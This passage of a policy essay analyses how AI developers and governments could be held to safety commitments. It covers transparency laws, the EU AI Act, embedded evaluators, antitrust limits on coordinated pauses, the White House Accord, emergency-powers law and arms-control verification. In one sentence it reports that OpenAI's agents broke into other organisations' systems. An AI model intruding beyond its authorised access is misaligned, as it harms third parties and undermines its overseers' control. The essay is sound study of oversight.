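New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and an office inside the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The legislature passed a stronger bill, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a version much closer to California's. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation, which makes developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. Anthropic supported all three, but Amodei wrote in June that transparency was no longer enough.

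Transparency laws mainly reduce distrust between companies, because each company can read what its rivals have promised and knows that lying about those promises is illegal. The laws don't remove most of the temptation to break commitments.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. The developer cannot escape these duties by editing its own framework. The European Commission can demand stronger safeguards, order a model off the market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $46 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be roughly $1.4 billion.

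The Act sets a real common minimum standard, but how strict it is remains uncertain because the Act does not specify how much risk is too much. A developer makes the first judgement, and the Commission has to decide whether to challenge it. The Act covers models that companies place on the European market, so a model that a Californian company uses only for its own research may fall outside it. Much of the danger from AI that builds better AI would arise from this kind of internal use.

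### Inspectors with employee-like access

Someone has to check a company's safeguards, whether a law requires them or the company promised them voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed embedded evaluators who would verify that a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He called this the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable.

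Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

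Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
- METR, in the third, has employee-like access and similar rights to publish.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Because Anthropic's arrangements with outside evaluators can be quite different, readers of an evaluator's report should check which tier the evaluator was in.

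OpenAI has promised embedded evaluators too, but agreeing on the terms has been difficult. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked developers in general to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about what evaluators could not see.

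Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is useful, but Anthropic chose METR and could decline to renew the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot choose its supervisor or send it away. The bank's supervisor also belongs to an authority that can order the bank to change. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out a test of independence under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. That removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wants to keep its access still has a reason to soften its criticism.

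Even inspectors with legal powers can fail. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve reviewed its own work and found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

Embedded evaluators are best at correcting self-serving judgement. If Anthropic's staff convince themselves that a model is safe enough, six people who do not depend on its release can read the same evidence and disagree in public. Evaluators also reduce distrust between rivals if the rivals learn what they find. They do less to curb the temptation to break commitments, since METR can publish a damning report but cannot stop a release.

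### Why rivals may not simply agree

If frontier developers distrust one another, they could sign a contract in which each promises to slow down and lets the others check that it has, but American antitrust law makes such a contract risky.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any benefits. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause by frontier AI labs is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

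A pause might be found unlawful even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, and that an industry could not escape the law by arguing that its work was an exception. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they claimed that competition was making their models unsafe. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with them because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders.

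The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and any rival with a similar model stop work until they have dealt with the danger. They describe four versions, and the antitrust risk differs between them:

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
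| Developers agree to pause under set conditions | High, because a court may treat it as a limit on output |
| Each developer contracts with one shared auditor, who triggers the pauses | In between: easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The law requires the pause | Largely gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Felstead points out that in the second version, the notification duties, verification methods and penalties for cheating that would make a pause work are also the best evidence that the companies made an illegal agreement.

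Antitrust law does not prevent a company from slowing down alone. Anthropic's six-week delay was lawful, and its 14-day wait is too. A rival could lawfully copy either without an agreement, because American courts do not infer a conspiracy merely from competitors behaving alike. Executives who say antitrust law forbids them to slow down are therefore wrong about acting alone, though they may be right about a binding agreement with rivals.

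Amodei has conceded that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. One form of support would be a federal waiver, in which officials promise not to sue. State attorneys general and customers could still sue, however, and customers can recover three times their losses. If a court decided that a pause had cost customers $1 billion, the companies would owe $3 billion. Before signing, companies would also have to consider whether the next administration would honour the waiver.

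Short of a full antitrust exemption, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could clarify the law by issuing guidance that they will judge good-faith safety work under the rule of reason, as Lawfare suggested in an earlier article. The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, supports room for joint testing, shared information and pooled resources, but not a general exemption. That seems right, because a few large companies that may lawfully agree on when to release products could use the same meetings to keep prices up and present this as safety work.

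Plaintiffs have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, to stop them from developing AI, according to a headline on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. A court order against all five would bind them at the same time, without any agreement between them. But American courts rarely forbid an activity unless plaintiffs can show that harm is imminent, which is hard to do with forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

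### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company is to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
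2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to see that the company fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet to develop common standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

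The accord's one real strength is that internal teams can report problems to directors whose job is to hear about them, which makes it harder for an executive in a hurry to bury a report. This helps against self-serving judgement inside a company, but it does little about distrust. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Six companies could therefore each pass an audit of a different standard.

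The accord does even less about temptation. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, found that it creates no new legal duties. A company that ignored it would face embarrassment, and perhaps a complaint that it had deceived the public. The accord also doesn't limit speed, so Gan's model predicted that it would not change the pace of the race.

### Who controls the company

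A company can also try to bind itself by writing its constitution so that the people who make the final decisions have less to gain from breaking a promise.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation incorporated in Delaware, where the law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. If a shareholder complained that a six-week delay wasted money, as one might in an ordinary company, the directors could reasonably reply that they must weigh those other interests too.

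The law permits restraint far more clearly than it requires it. Directors can usually defend any informed decision that a sensible person might have made, and only shareholders, not the people whom a dangerous model might hurt, can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance competing interests. Listing on the stock market has made suing easier. Shareholders of a private company need at least 2 per cent of the shares, but in a listed company shares worth $2 million are enough. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at listing at about $1.5 trillion, so a 2 per cent stake would have cost about $30 billion. A small fund that cares about safety could now afford to sue, although it would probably lose.

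Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger safeguard. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, but Anthropic gave them a special class of shares with the right to elect a majority of the board. A director whose seat depends on people who gain nothing from a launch has less reason to approve a risky one. Few other arrangements address the causes of both temptation and self-serving judgement.

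The trust can fail if its trustees are timid or depend on executives for their information. It can also fail if shareholders change its rules. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could do this without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's early backers knew what kind of company they were buying, but pension funds and traders who bought shares in November 2026 may care much more about the next quarter. The strength of the safeguard therefore depends on how large a majority is needed to remove it. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that before the listing Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Those warnings should make it harder for shareholders to claim later that a delay surprised them.

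OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, controlled by a nonprofit foundation. When it took this form in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding questions of safety and security. Someone outside OpenAI can therefore object if the directors put profit first in such a decision. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that this requires winning the race.

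The OpenAI Charter of 2018 contains a more unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. The exceptions in the safety frameworks, by contrast, let a company lower its safeguards when a careless rival gets ahead.

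This promise would reduce the pressure on the leader, which could take extra time without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to succeed. A company that has spent years competing with Anthropic or Google will easily find fault with them. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, and an agreement with a rival to stop making competing products would conflict with the Sherman Act. OpenAI could stop on its own without that legal risk, but it would then have no assurance about how the rival would use its lead. The promise would be more credible if OpenAI named an outside party to judge whether its conditions had been met and asked for antitrust clearance before any company was close to succeeding.

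### The laws that the companies propose

In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating frontier models somewhat as the United States regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a release if the risk was unacceptable.

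In his essay of 30 November, Amodei widened this into five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* summarises them:

1. Companies must assess a model's risks before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Independent testers must examine it, and the government may block an unsafe model.
3. Independent evaluators must have employee-like access.
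4. Companies may have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
5. Companies must meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule. Large companies often support a federal law to escape stricter state laws or lawsuits, so these two points make the proposal less favorable to Anthropic than it might look.

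Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published its own answer, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a requirement that companies demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They complained that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

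The two proposals differ mainly in who would be in charge:

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Congress and regulators | AI developers, through shared standards |
| Who checks | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not specified |
| What happens after a breach | The government can block training, internal use or release | Not specified |

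Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points to the gaps in the second column. Without a verifier, a company that distrusts its rivals has no more reason to slow down than before. However, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that in September OpenAI asked for legislation requiring independent assessments, incident reports and evaluations that a model would have to pass before release.

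OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. A shared measure would make it easier to tell who had passed a threshold. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company close to the limit could therefore make its model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI still deserves some credit for publishing figures that rivals can learn from.

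A law is more likely than it was a year ago. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate from January. But President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

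Some legislators think the proposals are far too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Their approach would leave companies less room to argue about thresholds. But someone would still have to decide which systems are too powerful, and would need testers and inspectors to do so.

### Entrenched companies, captured regulators and foreign rivals

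Critics object that the leading companies are asking for rules that suit them. Hot Air accuses Amodei of seeking regulation that would depend on institutions tied to Anthropic, its founders and its investors. The article is partisan, and its claims about personal ties need checking. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside the company.

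Rules often do help large companies. If a safety audit costs $20 million, a company with $40 billion in revenue spends 0.05 per cent of that on it, while a start-up with $40 million spends half. Legislators can solve most of this problem by exempting small companies, as SB 53 does from its main duties, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for exempting companies that don't work at the frontier. Such exemptions protect a start-up building a medical chatbot but not a new company that wants to compete at the frontier, so the objection still has some force in that case. But a model's capacity to cause harm does not depend on the size of its maker, so public money for a newcomer's audit is a better remedy than an exemption.

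A regulator may also come to serve the companies it regulates. It will need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the developers or hope to. Embedded evaluators also have a reason to please the companies as long as the companies choose them. A law could require companies to pay into a common fund, which a public body would use to hire evaluators, assign them to companies and replace each team every few years. Evaluators would then not lose work for displeasing a company. Publishing their findings would also let outsiders see if the regulator repeatedly ignored those findings.

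Politicians, too, can capture a regulator. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over contract terms, and a government with the power to block models could punish a company in the same way. Amodei's June proposal would limit that power to the four dangers and add protections against favouritism. A right to appeal quickly to a court would also help, although the two courts that reviewed the Pentagon's label reached opposite conclusions. Political capture seems a more serious worry than the cost to small companies, and it is a reason to require the regulator to give its evidence and reasons in writing.

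Finally, an American law could cover foreign models that companies sell in the United States, as the EU's does in Europe, but not what a foreign lab does at home. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics of the July statement by AI employees accused them of naivety about China. Amodei answers that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can protect that advantage in other ways. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he supports three bills to tighten export controls on advanced technology such as AI chips.

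This objection is more serious for some rules than for others. Risk reports and inspections take a company little time, so a foreign rival gains almost nothing from escaping them. A speed limit would slow a company down much more. If a new model would double the speed of a company's research, a 90-day wait sets the company back 45 days. With two new models a year, it loses three months each year. Anthropic estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, so a speed limit could use up the lead within a few years unless export controls slowed China too. Congress could reasonably pass the first three of Amodei's principles now, whatever China does, and let regulators shorten or extend the wait as the lead changes.

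### Writing a better exception

Until such a law exists, companies will keep writing their own exceptions. OpenAI's 2025 framework required rigorous confirmation and a public announcement before the company lowered a safeguard because of a rival, but it left the confirmation to OpenAI itself. A company that wants others to believe its exception is narrow could add three more rules to it.

Someone outside the company should confirm the facts before the exception applies. The company should name this person or body before it knows which answer it will want. If the exception depends on a rival's weak safeguards, an evaluator embedded in only one company cannot see enough to judge. An evaluator with access to both could answer yes or no without passing on either company's secrets.

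The company should announce the exception before using it, and state which safeguard it is suspending, which danger justifies this and what evidence it has. A rival accused of lacking a safeguard can then reply that it has one. If an announcement would reveal a weakness to attackers, the company should tell the regulator immediately and the public as soon as it has fixed the weakness.

Every exception should also expire, perhaps after 60 days, with the old safeguard returning unless the outside body confirms the danger again. Exceptions should not renew by default, since the wartime bombing of cities continued for years partly because stopping would have required a decision. The company should also keep the staff and equipment it needs to restore the safeguard when the exception expires.

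A company could still avoid these constraints by rewriting the clause. It can make that harder by promising that any change will take effect only 90 days after it is published. If the company puts the clause and the promise in the framework it publishes under SB 53, California can fine it for ignoring them. The fine is small, but the company would also be breaking the law publicly.

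## Rules and institutions that can hold states to their commitments

California can fine a company that ignores its own safety framework. Governments are harder to punish, because they write the laws, run the police and can keep evidence secret. A rule that restrains a government has to rely on those the government doesn't fully control, such as judges, opposition legislators and other countries. Governments are most tempted to ignore such rules in an emergency, and human rights law has a procedure for emergencies.

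### Suspending rights by the rules

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, lets a state suspend some of its obligations during an emergency. Under Article 4, the emergency must threaten "the life of the nation", and the government must proclaim it officially. The government may go only as far as the situation strictly requires. Its measures may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, or conflict with its other duties under international law.

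A government that meets these conditions may, for example, ban public meetings, limit travel or detain people with fewer safeguards than usual. But Article 4 lists rights that no emergency can suspend. A government may never kill arbitrarily, torture, enslave, jail people because they can't fulfil a contract, punish acts that were legal when they were committed, or deny that someone is a person before the law. Freedom of thought, conscience and religion also stays in force.

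The state must immediately tell the treaty's other members, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why. It must tell them again when the suspension ends.

Walzer would let a supreme emergency override even the ban on killing civilians, whereas Article 4 forbids some acts in any emergency. A defence ministry could follow Article 4 in its rules for military AI by listing which tests commanders may postpone in a crisis and which they may never postpone, such as a check that they can switch the system off.

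The weakness is that a government decides for itself whether the nation's life is at risk. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, can criticise the decision but can't overrule it. Governments also have to report their own derogations. In *Emergency and Escape* (2011), Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss found that derogations from 1976 to 2007 came mainly from stable democracies and from countries where courts could hold the government to account. This means that the governments most in need of monitoring are the least likely to report a derogation.

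The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no exit clause. When North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the UN Secretary-General replied that it could do so only if all the other members agreed. The Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, does allow withdrawal, and Poland left under that rule, but the convention did not allow Ukraine to suspend its obligations.

### Votes that get harder to win

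Someone still has to end the emergency. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to do this in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), which he wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Emergency powers would lapse unless the legislature renewed them, and each renewal would need a larger majority:

| Period | Votes needed | Opponents who can end it, out of 100 voting |
|---|---|---|
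| First week, or two if the legislature is not in session | None | – |
| Next two or three months | A majority | 50 |
| Next two months | 60% | 41 |
| Next two months | 70% | 31 |
| After that | 80% | 21 |

Ackerman thought a frightened country would give its leaders broad support at first, so his plan would require them to win more support as the shock wore off. After six or seven months, just over a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency. He would also give the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, because the opposition has the most reason to look for abuses.

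The scheme works only if there is an opposition. After terrorists killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, the French National Assembly extended the state of emergency by 551 votes to 6, far above any of Ackerman's thresholds. A president who wanted to suspend a testing rule for military AI might win similar support if both parties feared China.

France also shows how a government could get around the scheme. It extended its state of emergency six times and ended it on 1 November 2017, but by then parliament had written some of the emergency powers into ordinary law. Ordinary laws usually need only a simple majority. Ackerman's requirement for rising majorities would achieve little if a government could make its emergency powers permanent with fewer votes than it needed to renew them for two months.

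South Africa's constitution contains a milder version. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and every extension after the first needs the votes of 60 per cent of the members. In March 2020 the government responded to Covid-19 by declaring a "state of disaster" instead, under an ordinary statute that let a minister extend it month by month. It lasted just over two years. A strict rule for emergencies may therefore lead a government to use another law with looser limits, though this was not simply evasion, because the disaster law gave the government fewer powers than a state of emergency would have.

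### Breaking the law in the open

Oren Gross, another legal scholar, doubts that emergency powers stay exceptional once they are part of the law. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he suggests leaving the law unchanged. If officials believe that only an illegal act can prevent a disaster, they may break the law, but they must publicly admit what they did. The public then judges them, directly or through its representatives. It may excuse them with a pardon or an act of indemnity, or it may remove them from office, sue them or put them on trial.

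In the spring of 1861, at the start of the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army and allowed soldiers to detain people without the usual right to go before a judge, before Congress had approved either step. On 4 July he told Congress that he had acted "whether strictly legal or not", trusting that it would approve. Congress approved most of his military measures that summer, but did not authorise him to suspend the right to go before a judge until 1863.

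Gross's proposal resembles Walzer's idea of dirty hands, since the act stays illegal even when it is needed. An official who might go to prison has a strong reason to be sure that the danger is real. The law also stays as strict as before, so the next official can't claim a new legal power.

Public judgement may not restrain officials when the people judging them are the ones the act was meant to protect and its victims are few and unpopular. In 1942 the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from their homes. Congress supported the policy, and the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for disobeying it. The government apologised and paid compensation in 1988, 46 years too late to have worried the officials who made the decision.

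The demand for openness is also hard to meet with weapons. If an army announces that it skipped the tests on an AI system, it tells the enemy that the system may be unreliable. Officials would be tempted to wait until the war ended to admit it, and until then nobody could judge their decision.

### What governments do with emergency powers

Ackerman believes that well-designed emergency powers protect people, and Gross fears that they spread. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt tested part of this disagreement in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022). About nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions. Bjørnskov and Voigt scored these provisions on factors such as who may declare an emergency, who must approve it and what extra powers the executive gains, then compared the scores with deaths from natural disasters in more than 100 countries.

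Bjørnskov and Voigt found that, in equally severe disasters, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more advantages from declaring an emergency. If emergency powers helped governments to rescue people, fewer should have died. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this result, and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that basic human rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

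The link with deaths doesn't prove that the powers caused them. Countries with weak institutions may both give their leaders sweeping powers and handle floods badly, and it is hard to control for everything that makes a disaster deadly. Earthquakes and floods also differ from an arms race, in which a government can create some of the danger itself. But the study is evidence against the assumption that a government with more freedom to act will protect people better. It also gives some support to Ackerman's idea of making emergencies harder to prolong, although South Africa's experience shows that the rule has to cover the substitutes too.

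### Counting warheads

An agreement between two states to limit a weapon needs verification, so that each can tell whether the other is cheating. It needs limits on withdrawal, because a state that can withdraw without notice can prepare in secret first. It also needs penalties in proportion to the breach. If the only penalty is to end the treaty, the victim will probably ignore small violations, and the other side will learn how much it can get away with.

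New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in February 2011, had all of these. It allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed missiles or bombers and eight at other sites. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, their hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts had to show them its front end, with the warheads covered so that the inspectors could count them without learning how they were built.

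A few inspections can deter a good deal of cheating. Suppose a country misreports one missile in 20, and inspectors check ten missiles at random each year. Their chance of finding at least one false report is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, in the first year. That chance rises to about 79 per cent over three years, so a government planning to cheat for a decade should expect to be caught.

Under the New START nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to let them resume in August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later. The United States responded by refusing entry to Russian inspectors and withholding much of the same data that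 Russia was withholding. It said it would reverse these steps if Russia complied again, and it did not build beyond the treaty's limits.

The response was proportionate, but it didn't bring the inspectors back. Russia said it would keep to the limits until the treaty expired in February 2026, but nobody could check this on the ground any longer. Verification had worked for nine years, and during that time each side could see for itself that the other was reducing its forces. The treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale.

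New START also restricted withdrawal, though loosely. A state that wanted to leave had to give three months' notice and describe the "extraordinary events" that had put its supreme interests in danger. A state can't build many missiles in three months, but it might be able to train a powerful AI model, so an agreement on AI would need longer notice or faster inspections.

### Two more years in Geneva

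No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The existing law of war applies to them, and states have spent more than ten years discussing extra rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention, adopted in 1980, has separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers.

The person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone whose pilot chooses the target is not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

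The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) complains that some states have used this rule to obstruct meaningful progress. Still, on 4 September 2026 the convention's group of government experts agreed on a list of elements for a future instrument. According to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), the experts did not decide what legal form it should take.

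The members then met for their five-yearly review conference from 16 to 20 November. Campaigners wanted them to start negotiating a binding protocol and finish within a year. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states supported a binding instrument by the middle of the week. In the early hours of Saturday, the conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

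*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the progress a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee had supported a resolution in October calling for negotiations.

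Both reactions seem fair. The members have moved from discussing the problem to drafting an instrument, which they had not managed before. But they will need consensus again in 2028 to adopt a protocol, which would bind only the states that accepted it, and the convention has no inspectors.

A large group of willing states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere and adopt it by vote, as the supporters of the landmine ban did. Without the consensus rule, reluctant powers could not veto the treaty, so the group would get stricter rules sooner. But Russia, China and the United States would probably stay out, as they did with that ban. Campaigners can reasonably prefer a treaty without those powers if it makes the weapons harder to buy or more shameful to use. Such a treaty would be less useful to a country that expects one of those powers to attack it.

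### A hotline and an unwritten promise

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the subject "super intelligence".

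China and the United States held a first session on AI as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next was due on 27 November.

A warning channel would be useful in a case like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would show that a similar intrusion into the other's infrastructure was not deliberate. A prompt call could help. However, the public statements do not define an incident, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that they do not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

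The United States and China have had trouble with hotlines before. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the defence ministers. China declined. A channel for AI would be more reliable if both sides agreed in advance which events require a call and how quickly the other must answer. Regular test calls would also show whether each side answers.

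Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

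Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm each attack or only the whole operation, and nobody has answered this publicly. If confirming the operation were enough, a general could approve an offensive in the morning and leave thousands of autonomous drones to choose their own targets for the rest of the day.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, but doesn't refer to weapons. Both governments had put a narrower promise in writing in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden published a statement that humans should control the decision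 to use nuclear weapons.

At present the Shenzhen understanding has none of the three features that help an agreement hold. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding has no rule on exit, and without a text it would be hard to say what counts as a breach. It may still do some good if officers in both countries take it as guidance, but an army would have very little basis for relying on it.

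### Checking software

Sceptics think that better drafting would not solve this, because inspectors can't check software as they can count warheads. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) explain that whether a drone is autonomous may depend on its code rather than anything visible from outside. An army could show inspectors a drone that needs its operator's permission to attack, then remove that requirement with a software update the next day. A state could also copy the forbidden program in minutes and hide it on a memory stick. An army that let foreigners read its code would also be showing them how to defeat it.

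This is a good argument against a treaty that bans a kind of software and sends inspectors to look for it. But states can choose limits that leave more evidence:

| Limit | What outsiders could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above an agreed size | Chip sales, data centres, power use | Smaller runs with better methods |
| A person approves each attack | Secure records of past attacks | Software that the army has not yet used |
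| Prompt warning of incidents | Intrusions into the other country's systems | Accidents inside a laboratory |

Large training runs are the easiest to detect. The threshold in California's law is 10²⁶ operations. If a chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, finishing a run of that size in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes. Satellite images would show a building large enough to hold them, and the electricity company would know about it.

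Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that each chip should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it is working on. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints on a sample of chips matched the record. If a secret run used 3,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. The developer would not have to give the model to everyone who wanted reassurance. But the chips would need security features that a determined government could not defeat, and engineers have not yet shown that they can build them.

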